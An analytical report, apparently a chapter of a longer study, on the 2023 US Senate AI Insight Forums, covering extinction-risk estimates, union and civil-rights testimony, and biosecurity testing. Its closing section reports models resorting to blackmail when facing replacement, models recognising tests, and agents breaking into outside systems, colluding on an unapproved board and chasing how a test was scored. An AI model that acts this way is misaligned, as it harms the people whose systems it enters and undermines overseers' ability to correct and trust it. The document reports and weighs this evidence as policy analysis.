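Ng wrote "I just don't get it" about extinction. He had spoken to many of the leading people worried about it and thought most of their arguments amounted to "it could happen". He said he could no more prove that AI would never kill everyone than that radio signals from Earth would not attract murderous aliens. He also cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance of a disaster they can easily picture.

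Ng thought people should break a catastrophe into steps, estimate each one and multiply. He gave an example for the next 100 years:

| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice or stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |
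| **All three** | **1 in 10,000,000** |

At that rate, he calculated, humanity could expect to wait about a billion years for this kind of extinction.

The method is better than asking people for a single number because it shows exactly where they disagree. But the result depends heavily on the second and third steps, and Ng's figures for them are probably too low even if his first is right. Each figure should be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A system capable of seriously going rogue would probably also be good at hiding and acquiring power, and other systems trained the same way might share its faults. If the second and third steps each had an even chance, the total would be 1 in 4,000, which is 2,500 times Ng's answer. He also considered only one route to extinction. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and his assumptions debatable, so it is fairest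 to treat it as a demonstration of the method and give the final number little weight.

In his first estimate, he thought a rogue goal unlikely partly because advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. That doesn't address Russell's worry that a system might understand what people wanted and still pursue something else.

Ng was more persuasive about biological weapons. He wrote that ChatGPT can tell someone to find a good coach and train hard, but winning an Olympic medal remains very difficult. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would still be hard with AI's help. The later trial with novices, in which AI gave them no clear advantage in the laboratory, lends this view some support. Ng also expected an early warning, because drug companies would be producing cheap new cures before a poor terrorist group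 could design a deadly organism. This argument is less reassuring, because a new medicine needs years of trials in patients and a terrorist would skip them.

Ng thought exaggerated fears were already doing harm by putting students off careers in AI and distracting Congress from dangerous products. He suggested that large companies spread fear to keep out competitors, nonprofits to raise money, and individuals to earn speaking fees, though he accepted that some worried people were sincere. His own firm's investments give him an interest on the other side, and neither side's interests are evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

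### What they were willing to accept

| Speaker | Measures accepted or proposed |
|---|---|
| Montgomery, IBM | Binding rules on high-risk uses, with compulsory impact assessments |
| Mostaque, Stability AI | Reports from cloud companies on very large training runs; security guidelines for the most capable models; public money for testing |
| Surman, Mozilla | Binding rules for open and closed models; shared liability; a federal privacy law |
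| Zuckerberg, Meta | A role for Congress in supporting "innovation and safeguards", with no particular law |
| LeCun, Meta | Common standards for transparency and for testing models by attacking them |
| Ng, AI Fund | Stricter rules for riskier and more widely used applications; compulsory transparency; more money for government experts |
| Omaar, ITIF | An institute to detect AGI |
| Casado, Andreessen Horowitz | None |

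Several of these measures overlap with what the safety researchers wanted. Reports on large training runs would give the government much of the information that Bengio and Tegmark hoped to get from registration. Ng wanted Congress to fund NIST and the Department of Energy, and to require them to work out realistic disaster scenarios and estimate the chance of each. Amodei had also asked Congress to fund NIST in July.

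Casado offered no such common ground in his statement, and he later opposed rules much milder than Altman's licences. In 2024 he was among the investors who campaigned most forcefully against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Fortune (2024) reported that after the bill's defeat he said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation.

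## What unions and civil-rights groups told Congress

Like Montgomery, unions and civil-rights groups wanted Congress to regulate what people do with AI. But they did not trust companies to assess themselves, and they wanted workers and the public to be able to refuse a system altogether. They spoke mostly about present harms, and much of their evidence came from hospitals, workplaces and elections.

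### Bargaining over AI at work

At the first forum, Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, relayed the account of Ed Stackhouse, a worker who rated the results of Google's search and AI products. According to NABET-CWA's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*, Shuler told the senators and executives how Google's working conditions affected the quality of those results. Developers also use human ratings to make their models safer, as Russell had explained in July, so treating raters badly could make AI products less safe as well as lower their quality.

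Randi Weingarten, the head of the American Federation of Teachers, attended the same forum. In the union's *AFT's Weingarten Calls for AI Guardrails, Smart Regulation*, she said AI raised serious concerns "for democracy and humankind", and the union urged Congress not to leave oversight to the companies that had created the technology.

The unions made their main case at the workforce forum on 1 November. Claude Cummings Jr., president of the Communications Workers of America, told senators that collective bargaining was an essential safeguard because a union contract gives workers a say in how their employer uses AI. According to the union's account of his remarks, he also wanted the government to ban abusive surveillance at work, protect workers' privacy, and guarantee a right to appeal AI decisions to a human. The union's secretary-treasurer, Ameenah Salaam, submitted its written comments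 (Salaam, in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*).

UNITE HERE (2023), which represented almost 300,000 hospitality workers, told the forum that its members increasingly faced robots, surveillance and algorithmic management, in which software does a supervisor's job. Ben Begleiter, a researcher at the union, told Miller that union representation was the best and perhaps the only way to include workers' voices.

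This is a weak answer for the many Americans who have no union. Claude Cummings's three rules would protect them too, but a right to appeal helps only after the employer has installed the system. Even a strong union may also want a law. Miller reported that the actors' union had just won substantial control over digital copies of its members in its deal with the film studios. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, still asked the seventh forum for a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The union's contract binds only the studios that sign it, so it doesn't cover anyone else who clones an actor's voice.

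The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* (2023) reported that mostly staff attended the day's sessions, including the workforce discussion, because senators had to vote on a spending package. Schumer told reporters afterwards that speakers had asked for worker input and wanted employers to avoid replacing people completely.

### The nurses' demand for proof of safety

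Bonnie Castillo, a registered nurse, ran National Nurses United, a union with nearly 225,000 members. Her *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum: Workforce* (2023) described a program, already in use at hundreds of hospitals, that was supposed to warn staff about sepsis, an often fatal complication of infection. Outside researchers found that it missed over 67 percent of cases.

This was her best example, because it did not rely on claims by the union or the manufacturer. Her other examples were weaker. Nurses in Michigan reported that automated handover notes had omitted that patients had Covid or low white blood cell counts, so staff were needlessly exposed and vulnerable patients were placed on Covid or flu units. She also cited four deaths linked to faults in the electronic records of the Veterans Affairs hospitals. Those deaths show that bad software can kill, but a records system does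 not necessarily use AI.

Castillo wanted Congress to apply the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a threat to health before science has fully established its cause. Developers and hospitals would have to prove that a system was safe and effective for the specific patients and staff involved. Bengio made a very similar demand of AI developers a month later.

She wanted the proof before anyone tested the technology on human beings, which is a stricter standard than drug regulators apply. Taken literally, it would rule out most new medicines, which need trials in patients. A hospital could partly meet this standard by running a program on old records, and then alongside nurses who ignored its advice.

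Castillo also said that AI companies and hospitals argue that nurses are liable for mistakes because they can override the software, but do little to help nurses understand it or decide how to use it. Some companies' contracts forbid users to discuss a product's faults in public. She asked Congress to ban these gag clauses, give clinicians a legal right to override AI, and make developers and employers liable for harm it causes.

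She did not think a right to override was enough, so she wanted nurses to be able to bargain over whether a hospital adopted AI at all. Hospitals would have to bargain as a condition of taking part in Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, which few could afford to leave.

She also proposed barring employers from tracking workers off duty, monitoring their own devices, or disciplining anyone on the basis of data from AI surveillance. Neither employers nor developers would be allowed to sell workers' data. She warned that managers could use constant monitoring to watch union activity.

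The union had jobs to protect, and Castillo overstated one point when she wrote that nursing "by its very definition, cannot be automated". Researchers would need trials to find out whether software can do part of a nurse's work. But the sepsis program supports her more modest claim that hospitals may rely on software before anyone has shown that it works. A week after the forum, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts had her statement entered into the record of a public Senate hearing.

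### Hewitt and the 85,000 robocalls

Civil-rights groups were worried about the 2024 presidential election. Maya Wiley led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 240 organisations, and attended the first forum. Two weeks later she spoke at a public hearing on AI and elections (Wiley (2023), in *Statement of Maya Wiley*).

Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, described a court case to the fifth forum. Before the 2020 election, two men had sent 85,000 automated phone calls, largely to Black Americans, to discourage them from voting by mail. *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023) explains that the recording falsely said voters' details would go into a public database, which police would use to execute warrants, credit card companies to collect debts, and health officials to force people to be vaccinated.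 Hewitt's organisation sued, and a federal court ordered the calls to stop. The court later ruled that the men had violated the Voting Rights Act and the Ku Klux Klan Act.

The men hired a voice actor for a few hundred dollars and sent the calls for $1,000, or just over a cent each. AI could hardly make such a scheme much cheaper, but Hewitt thought it could make one far more effective. The men had picked their targets by postal code, whereas someone using AI could pick individual voters from data on their interests and behaviour, write to them in their own language and clone the voice of a person they trusted. For example, he said, voters could be falsely told on election day that their polling place had lost power and the vote had been postponed, and officials might not be able to correct the message in time.

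Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Miller that in such cases a bad actor does the intimidating, not the technology, and that existing laws still apply. The robocall case partly supports her, because the Lawyers' Committee won it under laws written long before modern AI. But the court did not rule that the men had broken those laws until March 2023, more than two years after the election. Hewitt wanted developers to have clear duties to prevent harm, because no government could bring every case itself. He proposed five principles:

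- **Civil rights:** a ban on discrimination that covers online services and algorithms.
- **Assessment:** checks for discrimination and bias both before and after a system goes into use.
- **Duty of care:** developers and the organisations using their products must make sure they are safe and effective, and are liable if they aren't.
- **Transparency:** people can find out when, how and why someone is using AI.
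- **Data protection:** no training on the data of people who have not consented, and safeguards on combining voter records with private information.

In December, his organisation turned its ideas into a model bill, the Online Civil Rights Act, which twenty other groups endorsed, according to the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

### Systems that discriminate and systems that do not work

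AI can also discriminate without anyone trying to deceive. Lisa Rice represented the National Fair Housing Alliance, a group with 200 member organisations, at the fourth forum (Rice (2023), in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice*). Yvette Badu-Nimako of the National Urban League, another civil-rights organisation, also attended. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, later quoted Rice as saying that these systems were still doing what they were originally meant to do, "perpetuating disparate outcomes". The think tank said AI had added to old inequalities and made landlords' and lenders' reasons harder to see, though it did not consider AI the main cause of housing discrimination.

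Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told Miller at the same forum that some AI products, such as software that judges job applicants from videos, do not seem to work for anyone. A test for bias could miss this, because a useless product might treat every group equally badly. Narayanan therefore wanted companies to disclose how well their products worked, and suggested minimum performance standards for products used in especially consequential decisions.

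Cynthia Rudin of Duke University told Miller that in fields such as health care and criminal justice, the law should forbid even a model that works if people cannot understand it and someone can build an equally accurate one that they can understand. Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at Hugging Face, would have liked more discussion of whether people had consented to the use of their data.

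### Impact assessments

Several of these proposals depend on an impact assessment, a study of whom a system may affect and what could go wrong. Miller reported that Hewitt compared his version to the environmental review of a construction project. The assessment has to continue after launch because a system may behave differently with new people. For example, a hiring program that was fair to applicants in one city might be unfair in another.

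Montgomery had also asked for impact assessments in May, but under her plan the company would run the tests and vouch for the results. Janet Haven, the executive director of the research institute Data & Society, wanted the assessments to lead to a decision. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), submitted to the eighth forum, she stressed the option of not using AI if testing showed that a system was unsafe, ineffective or a violation of people's rights. Without that option, a company could assess a harmful system and still deploy it. Someone would also have to decide how much bias or error was too much, and Narayanan's performance standards could help with that.

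Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told the second forum that Congress should authorise or fund tools for assessing risk and auditing AI. She argued that regulation could help innovation, as when the Clean Air Act encouraged carmakers to adopt catalytic converters. Her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation* (Nelson, 2023) listed seven points on which she saw a growing consensus, including safe systems, data privacy, notice when AI is in use, and freedom to opt out.

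She probably overestimated the agreement, because Andreessen, who opposes AI regulation, was a guest at the same forum. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Miller that the tension over regulation was very visible but did not seem insurmountable. Givens asked for baseline standards and, according to the center's account, urged Congress to reject the idea that dealing with AI's harms hinders innovation.

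### How they treated long-term risk

Haven accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible but ranked it below present harms. She wrote that it was one risk on a spectrum and did not need a separate kind of regulation. She thought Congress should not focus mainly on threats that were "by definition, unprovable and unfalsifiable". She argued that nuclear policymakers had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people, and that there was no comparable evidence for AI.

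Although the comparison with nuclear weapons is a good reason to be less certain about AI, it is a poor reason to wait, since much of the evidence about nuclear weapons came from the destruction of two cities. Haven's word "unfalsifiable" is also too strong. In the same statement, she praised researchers for testing whether AI could help create new poisons and biological weapons. Those tests could have shown that the fear was unfounded, so at least part of the catastrophic risk could be tested.

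Her second, better argument was that rules for present harms would also create the means to deal with later ones. If developers had to test their systems and report the results, Congress would learn about dangerous abilities sooner. If they had to disclose their training data, experts could tell them what to leave out, such as information useful for making chemical weapons. And a government with the power to stop the use of a biased benefits system would already have some experience blocking harmful systems.

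But her rules, like Montgomery's plan, might not catch a model that escapes during training. And "the option not to use AI" protects a hospital or city that declines to buy a system, but not people threatened by someone else's system. Bourgon wanted a ban on building smarter-than-human AI for that reason.

The positions of two other guests at the eighth forum are less clear. Ballantyne filed no statement. The Office of Senator Schumer lists one from Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia. Miller quotes neither guest on long-term risk.

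Okezue Bell, president of Fidutam, a civil-society group with over 1,500 members, rejected the choice between present and future dangers. Fidutam's *AI Insight Forum Statement* called it a "false choice". Bell told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential risks. The statement also cited exploitative data work and warned that, if nobody dealt with these problems, they could leave citizens and democracy in a state of collapse.

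The collapse of a democracy would be a catastrophe, but people can survive it, unlike extinction. Fidutam also claimed that solving problems such as biased policing and mass surveillance would "invariably" help to align AI with human values. It might help, but a police department could remove the bias from its software without learning anything about how to shut down an AI system that resists.

Bell's argument fits better with the slower loss of control that Bengio described in December, in which organisations gradually hand their decisions to AI. A nurse's right to override software, or a worker's right to appeal to a person, would counter that. Neither Castillo nor Claude Cummings presented these rights as protection against catastrophe, but the rights may be the clearest example of a rule aimed at present harms that also reduces a long-term risk.

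### Common ground with the safety researchers

| Measure | Unions and civil-rights groups | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | For bias, before and after use (Hewitt); for safety with particular patients (Castillo) | Independent audits for dangerous abilities (Bengio, Tegmark) |
| Liability | Developers and the organisations using AI (Hewitt, Castillo) | Developers (Tegmark); possibly those who release dangerous open models (Russell) |
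| Human control | Right to override (Castillo); appeal to a person (CWA) | Kill switch (Russell); an off-switch for regulators (Bengio) |
| Refusal | No use of systems that fail their tests (Haven) | No building of smarter-than-human AI for now (Bourgon) |

One law could require many of these tests, but different people would have to carry them out. An auditor who can tell whether a program rejects too many Black tenants may know nothing about viruses. Liability would work better for the harms the unions described than for those the researchers described, because a hospital can compensate a family for a missed case of sepsis, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

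Both groups also distrusted voluntary promises. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told Miller after the ninth forum that national-security agencies had raced to adopt AI while enforceable safeguards had "barely taken shape". His organisation and the Brennan Center for Justice objected to exemptions for the military and intelligence agencies. Bourgon likewise wanted no exceptions for governments or militaries in the international limits on chips he proposed. The civil-liberties lawyers opposed exemptions because they feared what the agencies would do with AI, while Bourgon feared that the agencies would lose control of it.

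### Where they conflicted

The hardest disagreement was over what counts as high risk. Safety researchers worried most about systems that are too capable, while Castillo and Narayanan worried about systems that do their jobs badly. The sepsis program would probably fall far below any threshold based on computing power, and the robocallers needed only a recording. But a rule that covered only jobs, housing and health care could miss a general-purpose model that helps someone design a virus. Congress would need both kinds of rule, though each side tended to argue for the kind it knew best.

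They also disagreed about who should decide. Bengio's secure laboratories and Bourgon's test of scientific consensus would both have given experts the main say. Haven wanted Congress to make developers consult affected communities from a system's design to its retirement, even if public input sometimes overrode a company's business interests. She objected to the usual meaning of alignment, since a system can be perfectly aligned with a government or company that has bad aims. Russell blamed social media's harms on a badly chosen objective, but Haven thought such systems could be doing exactly what their owners wanted, which was to make a profit, and that better engineering would not change that.

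They also disagreed about open models. Nelson, Narayanan and Deborah Raji, the audit researcher from the first forum, signed a Mozilla statement in October that favoured a range of approaches to openness. The statement, as quoted by Miller, called the idea that only tight proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Bengio wanted no more releases of large models.

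The most bitter complaints were about who got attention. Fidutam said that wealthy followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has many supporters who worry about the far future, drew support away from groups fighting algorithmic injustice and could drown out underrepresented communities. It also accused some prominent figures associated with the movement of racism, which, even if true, would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Unions had more places at the forums than the people warning of catastrophe, so the complaint about attention applies better to the July hearing and private funding than to Schumer's guest lists.

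Nelson told the second forum that "now is not the time to pause", meaning that Congress should act. Tegmark, a guest at the forum who had helped write the pause letter, also wanted Congress to act, but he was asking for licences, while she wanted laws on data, discrimination and consumer protection.

The two camps later moved closer together. In 2026, Shuler called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous", according to *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*, from Senator Sanders' office. That spring, the AFL-CIO's technology institute helped lead a letter from 40 organisations asking Congress to put workers at the centre of AI legislation. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute signed after the letter went to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers*.

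## The dispute over whether extinction risk needs legislation now

People from all these groups discussed extinction risk at the eighth AI Insight Forum on 6 December 2023. Bourgon wanted Congress to act before anyone built AI systems more capable than people, while Ng and Casado thought the danger too speculative to justify a law. Kaplan of Anthropic and Mądry of OpenAI took the danger seriously but did not ask for legislation in their written statements.

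### How the forum went

The session was due to begin at 10:30 a.m., according to Schumer's *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Today’s Bipartisan AI Insight Forums*. Schumer and Young were to lead the hour on risks, and Rounds and Heinrich the hour on solutions. Miller described the room as more crowded than usual.

Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, told the guests he wanted to consider "what guardrails, if any," the country needed, not to cause panic. He asked whether AI could make it easier to create a deadly new pathogen, how AI systems would interact as people supervised them less, how many breakthroughs remained before superintelligence, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed down.

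He then asked everyone to avoid comparing AI to fire, electricity, nuclear power or bioweapons. Ng's written statement, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, had already compared AI to electricity, and Bengio's had compared advanced models to uranium. Schumer himself called superintelligent AI a "digital god", the kind of language Omaar objected to.

According to Miller, Schumer asked all seventeen guests to give their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the chances of a disastrous and a good outcome from AGI, in thirty seconds or less. This was the question people remembered, but it is not in Schumer's prepared text. Miller reports several answers about doom but none about hope.

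Some guests found it surreal to hear Schumer's question about p(doom) in the Senate. Bourgon was encouraged that senators took the subject seriously enough to ask, and gave a figure "somewhere in the double digits". That figure can be consistent with Bourgon's earlier written claim that extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built smarter-than-human AI before they solved alignment, because the claim is conditional. For example, someone who sees a 50 percent chance of that happening, and an 80 percent chance of extinction if it does, has a p(doom) of at least 40 percent. As Miller reports the question, Schumer did not specify a date or say whether the guests should assume that governments would act, so two people could give different numbers without disagreeing.

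Afterwards, Schumer told reporters that the guests had been calmer than many of the experts who had warned about AI in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Attendees still described a clear divide over how serious the risk was. Young didn't want to sort risks into "doomsday level" and everything else because he saw many gradations in between, and he hoped for a way to measure them.

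### Whether the exact probability matters

Bourgon told Miller that he did not think it useful to settle on an exact number. Whether the risk was a coin flip (50 percent), two heads in a row (25 percent) or Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers (about 17 percent), he considered it "unacceptably high". Congress does not need to know which figure is right if it would do the same thing at 17 percent as at 50.

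Congress would need to know whether the true figure was anywhere near 17 percent. The table below gives the expected number of deaths for several probabilities of extinction, assuming a world population of eight billion.

| Chance of extinction | Where the figure comes from | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Coin flip | 4 billion |
| 1 in 4 | Two heads in a row | 2 billion |
| 1 in 6 | Russian roulette | 1.3 billion |
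| 1 in 4,000 | Ng's three steps, with even odds for the last two | 2 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | Ng's own estimate, over 100 years | 800 |

The risks in the first three rows would justify almost any law that worked, and the risk in the fourth would justify a serious one. The last amounts to eight deaths a year worldwide, fewer than many hazards that Congress ignores. The calculation leaves out the generations who would never be born, and anyone who counts them as a loss would find even the last row alarming. Bourgon's remark doesn't answer Ng, though it is a good reply to someone arguing over whether the risk is 20 percent or 40.

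Russell rejected the question of how likely catastrophe was. He told Miller that the threat was "not a probability, it's a decision problem", because people were deciding what would happen, not predicting the weather. His objection has merit because a single p(doom), or probability of catastrophe, combines how dangerous the technology is with how well governments will respond to it. An expert might give a low number because they trust Congress to act, and a senator who took that number as a reason to do nothing would undermine the assumption behind it.

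A senator deciding whether to vote for a law to reduce the risk of extinction would want two estimates of that risk, one with the law and one without it. Nobody has reported that Schumer asked for them.

Omaar also declined to give a number. She told Miller that her p(doom) for AGI was about the same as for "other hypothetical, but yet unproven, risks", such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. This comparison is even less useful here than it was in her written statement, because unproven risks do not all have the same probability. The atomic bomb was also hypothetical and unproven before 1945, and the risk from the accelerator was tiny because physicists had strong evidence from nature that it was safe.

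A more important difference for legislation is that several AI companies were openly trying to build AGI, whereas the physicists were not trying to make a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Part of what Omaar called hypothetical was therefore something companies planned to do. They might fail, or succeed and find AGI harmless, but neither possibility makes the risk comparable to the collider's.

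Ng made the argument more broadly, noting that earlier general-purpose technologies had also caused worries that proved unjustified. This is some reason to doubt any new alarm. But nobody would have survived to record a technology that wiped out humanity, so people would see a reassuring history whether the risk was small or moderate.

### Who should have to prove what

Russell thought the burden of proof lay with the sceptics. He told Miller that people had a right to doubt the danger only if they already knew how to prevent it. He said that many people in the room had denied the risk but nobody had claimed to know the solution.

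Taken literally, Russell's rule is too strict, because someone can doubt that an asteroid is about to hit the Earth without knowing how to deflect one. It is fairer when applied to people who expect AGI soon and still see no danger, because they have to explain why humans would stay in control of it.

Ng argued that it was unreasonable to demand proof that AI would never kill everyone, because no one could provide it. He was right, but Congress could accept his point and still adopt the narrower requirements that Russell and Bengio wanted for developers. In his statement for the forum, Russell proposed requiring proof that a system would not, for example, copy itself, break into other computers or reveal classified information. Regulators could test for each of these, though he admitted that "safe" alone was too vague a requirement. Bengio wanted scientific evidence about each potentially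 dangerous system before full training.

A week after the forum, Ng (2023) described a test he had run in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*. He gave GPT-4 a mock function for starting a global nuclear war, then told it to reduce carbon emissions and said that humans were their biggest cause. He tried many different wordings, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change. He concluded that the chance of AI wiping people out by accident, while pursuing an innocent but badly specified goal, was "vanishingly small".

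The experiment was worth doing, and it counts against a crude version of the King Midas problem, in which a machine takes an instruction literally and fails to see that people would object. But the correct choice was very obvious, and GPT-4 had no long task to finish and nothing to gain from bending the rules. Bourgon also thought that the systems of 2023 did not threaten humanity's existence, so he would have expected the same result.

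### Russell's remark about financial interest

Russell recalled that answers of zero matched "almost perfectly" with a financial interest in AI, and he found it "a bit disappointing" how much people's interests dictated their beliefs.

If Russell remembered correctly, senators had good reason to distrust the zeros. But nobody published a tally, and the other guests Miller quoted did not confirm the pattern. At least six of the seventeen guests ran, worked for or invested in technology companies: Ng, Casado, Kaplan, Mądry, Robert Playter of Boston Dynamics and Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice-security company Pindrop. Two of the six probably did not answer zero. Kaplan wanted to "err on the side of caution", and *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023) called it imperative to take catastrophic risk "extremely seriously". That would leave at most four of the six who could have answered zero.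 One of them, Ng, gave a tiny but nonzero estimate in writing, though he may have rounded it down in a thirty-second answer if he was among those Russell meant.

Even a real link between people's financial interests and their views on AI risk would not show that money had shaped anyone's opinion. People who think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it, so the belief may have come first. Kaplan and Mądry also had money at stake, since their companies could gain from a reputation for taking danger seriously.

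### Waiting for better evidence

Two biologists at the forum gave senators a more practical account of whether to act or wait. They discussed biological weapons, which could cause a catastrophe short of extinction, but the same problem of timing applies to extinction risk.

Casagrande's company, Gryphon Scientific, had tested language models for Anthropic. His team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of making and using a biological weapon, and asked each at least ten times because a model's answers vary. Casagrande (2023) reported in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* that the models often made mistakes but answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. The team also asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times using versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier. The simulated older models did significantly worse.

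Casagrande said that his team would probably have concluded a year earlier that the risk was low, and that models that could truly help an attacker might already be available a year later. Legislators who wait for conclusive evidence may therefore get it too late to use it. His forecast assumed that models would keep improving and that better answers would make a real attack easier. The later laboratory trial with novices gives some reason to doubt the second assumption.

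Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California, also wanted more evidence but was more worried about acting too soon. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, described a neglected doomsday scenario in which fear leads to unnecessary restrictions on AI in biotechnology, and people die for lack of new drugs or go hungry because food production has stalled. He asked every team testing AI for biological dangers how much of a model's advice was already on the internet, and wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had made that comparison.

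Casagrande's statement described a study by RAND and his company in which some teams planned a biological attack on paper with the help of a language model and others used only the internet. The teams with the model planned the operational side significantly better but did no better on the science. He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams, so the two men disagreed less than it first appears. Both wanted larger comparisons, which Congress could fund without deciding who was right.

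Ng thought that AI would help with only part of an attack. He pointed out that if a tool speeds up a step that takes 10 percent of the effort, at least 90 percent of the effort remains. This is true if the attacker could complete every step without AI, but more slowly. But if one step is impossible without expert knowledge, an AI system that supplies the knowledge could make the attack possible, however little of the total effort it saves. Ng accepted a version of this when he wrote that AI might be dangerous if it revealed procedures that were not publicly known.

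Mądry argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing steadily more powerful systems lets a company see how people misuse them and improve its safeguards. His team was also trying to measure and forecast catastrophic risks, including the risk of models acting autonomously, so that discussion could move beyond hypothetical scenarios. Learning from releases suits mistakes that a company can correct, but a mistake that would leave nobody able to correct it has to be caught before release, so much depends on whether the tests work.

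### Whether to deal with present harms first

According to Bell, the guests argued less about whether AGI was possible than about whether it should be the main doomsday scenario. He told Miller that many of them thought dealing with near-term concerns would help prevent long-term ones. Data & Society (2023) reported that Haven had made this case to the senators. In her written statement, she added that the public also wanted near-term concerns dealt with, citing surveys in which most Americans worried about AI in hiring, health care and privacy.

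The surveys show that people cared about present harms, but not that they wanted Congress to ignore extinction risk. In the Center for AI Safety's own poll, most Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. People can worry about both, as Bell's group, Fidutam, did. It consulted the Future of Life Institute about AGI and had recruited members of a student alignment group at Stanford.

In *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, Casado (2023) warned that unfounded fears might distract from cybersecurity and consumer data protection. Axios had often heard the same complaint before the forum. The concern is legitimate because Congress passes few major laws in a year. But Russell wrote that he did not want existing harms neglected, and Bourgon told the Washington Examiner that there was general agreement on the need to address problems AI was already causing. Nobody at this forum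 publicly argued that present harms should wait.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* proposes a compromise in which policymakers spend most of their time on urgent risks but must "eventually" face the existential one if companies want to build generally intelligent systems. Whether extinction risk needs legislation now then depends on how soon "eventually" is.

### How much time the witnesses thought there was

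In July, Bengio told senators that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. In December he added that Hinton and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, put AGI in the same range. Bourgon reported that a growing number of researchers thought it likely within ten years. Russell wrote that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than people had estimated.

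Marcus had suggested a much longer period at the May hearing. While discussing jobs, he supposed in passing that AGI might take fifty years, which would give 25 more Congresses time to legislate. He did not defend the number as a forecast.

These estimates did not determine what people wanted from Congress. Marcus thought AGI was far away but signed the pause letter because he worried about other dangers too. LeCun shared Bengio's range but opposed Bengio's plan to stop companies from releasing more large models. LeCun expected engineers to have time to make advanced AI safe as they built it, so the two men disagreed about how hard that would be.

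Russell argued that it was far better to prepare now and find there was plenty of time than to prepare too late "and find our species at a dead end". This is persuasive for measures with few drawbacks, such as research and testing. It is less persuasive for measures with serious drawbacks, because Titus's point about lost medicines applies for as long as a restriction lasts. A country that banned an important technology fifty years early would go without its benefits for all that time.

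### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Since the forum, laboratory experiments have reproduced some of the behaviour that Bengio feared. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies and let them read the staff's email. Some models resorted to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few good alternatives, so the result shows that models can behave this way but doesn't measure how often they would in ordinary use.

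Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts produced with the backing of over 30 countries. In February 2026, the experts concluded that existing systems still lacked the abilities needed for loss-of-control scenarios, but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. They also found that models had become more likely to recognise a test. This weakens the reassurance from experiments like Ng's, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

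In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers on AI's long-term effects for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The typical answer to one version was 5 percent, which is below Bourgon's figure and far above Ng's. The survey shows that the worry was common in the field, though researchers who build AI have no special record of predicting its effects on civilisation.

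The Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* in June 2026. Its median expert expected AGI, under a demanding definition, by 2050 if it arrives this century. That date is within Bengio's range and more than twenty years before the end of Marcus's fifty-year period.

The most direct new evidence came from AI agents that went beyond what their developers authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unapproved board. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until a week after the attack ended. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its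 models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

These incidents weaken arguments that Ng and Haven made to senators in 2023. Ng thought a rogue AI unlikely partly because advanced systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law. The agents broke into another company's computers, whether or not they knew this. He also gave less than a 1 percent chance that other leading AI systems would fail to notice or stop a rogue one. In July, more than half of the agents took part. They were not independent systems assigned to watch for trouble, so the case is not a fair test of his estimate, but it makes a figure below 1 percent hard to defend. The incidents also weaken Haven's claim that no empirical evidence justified a primary focus on uncontrollable AI, though the systems involved fall far short of the superintelligence she had in mind.

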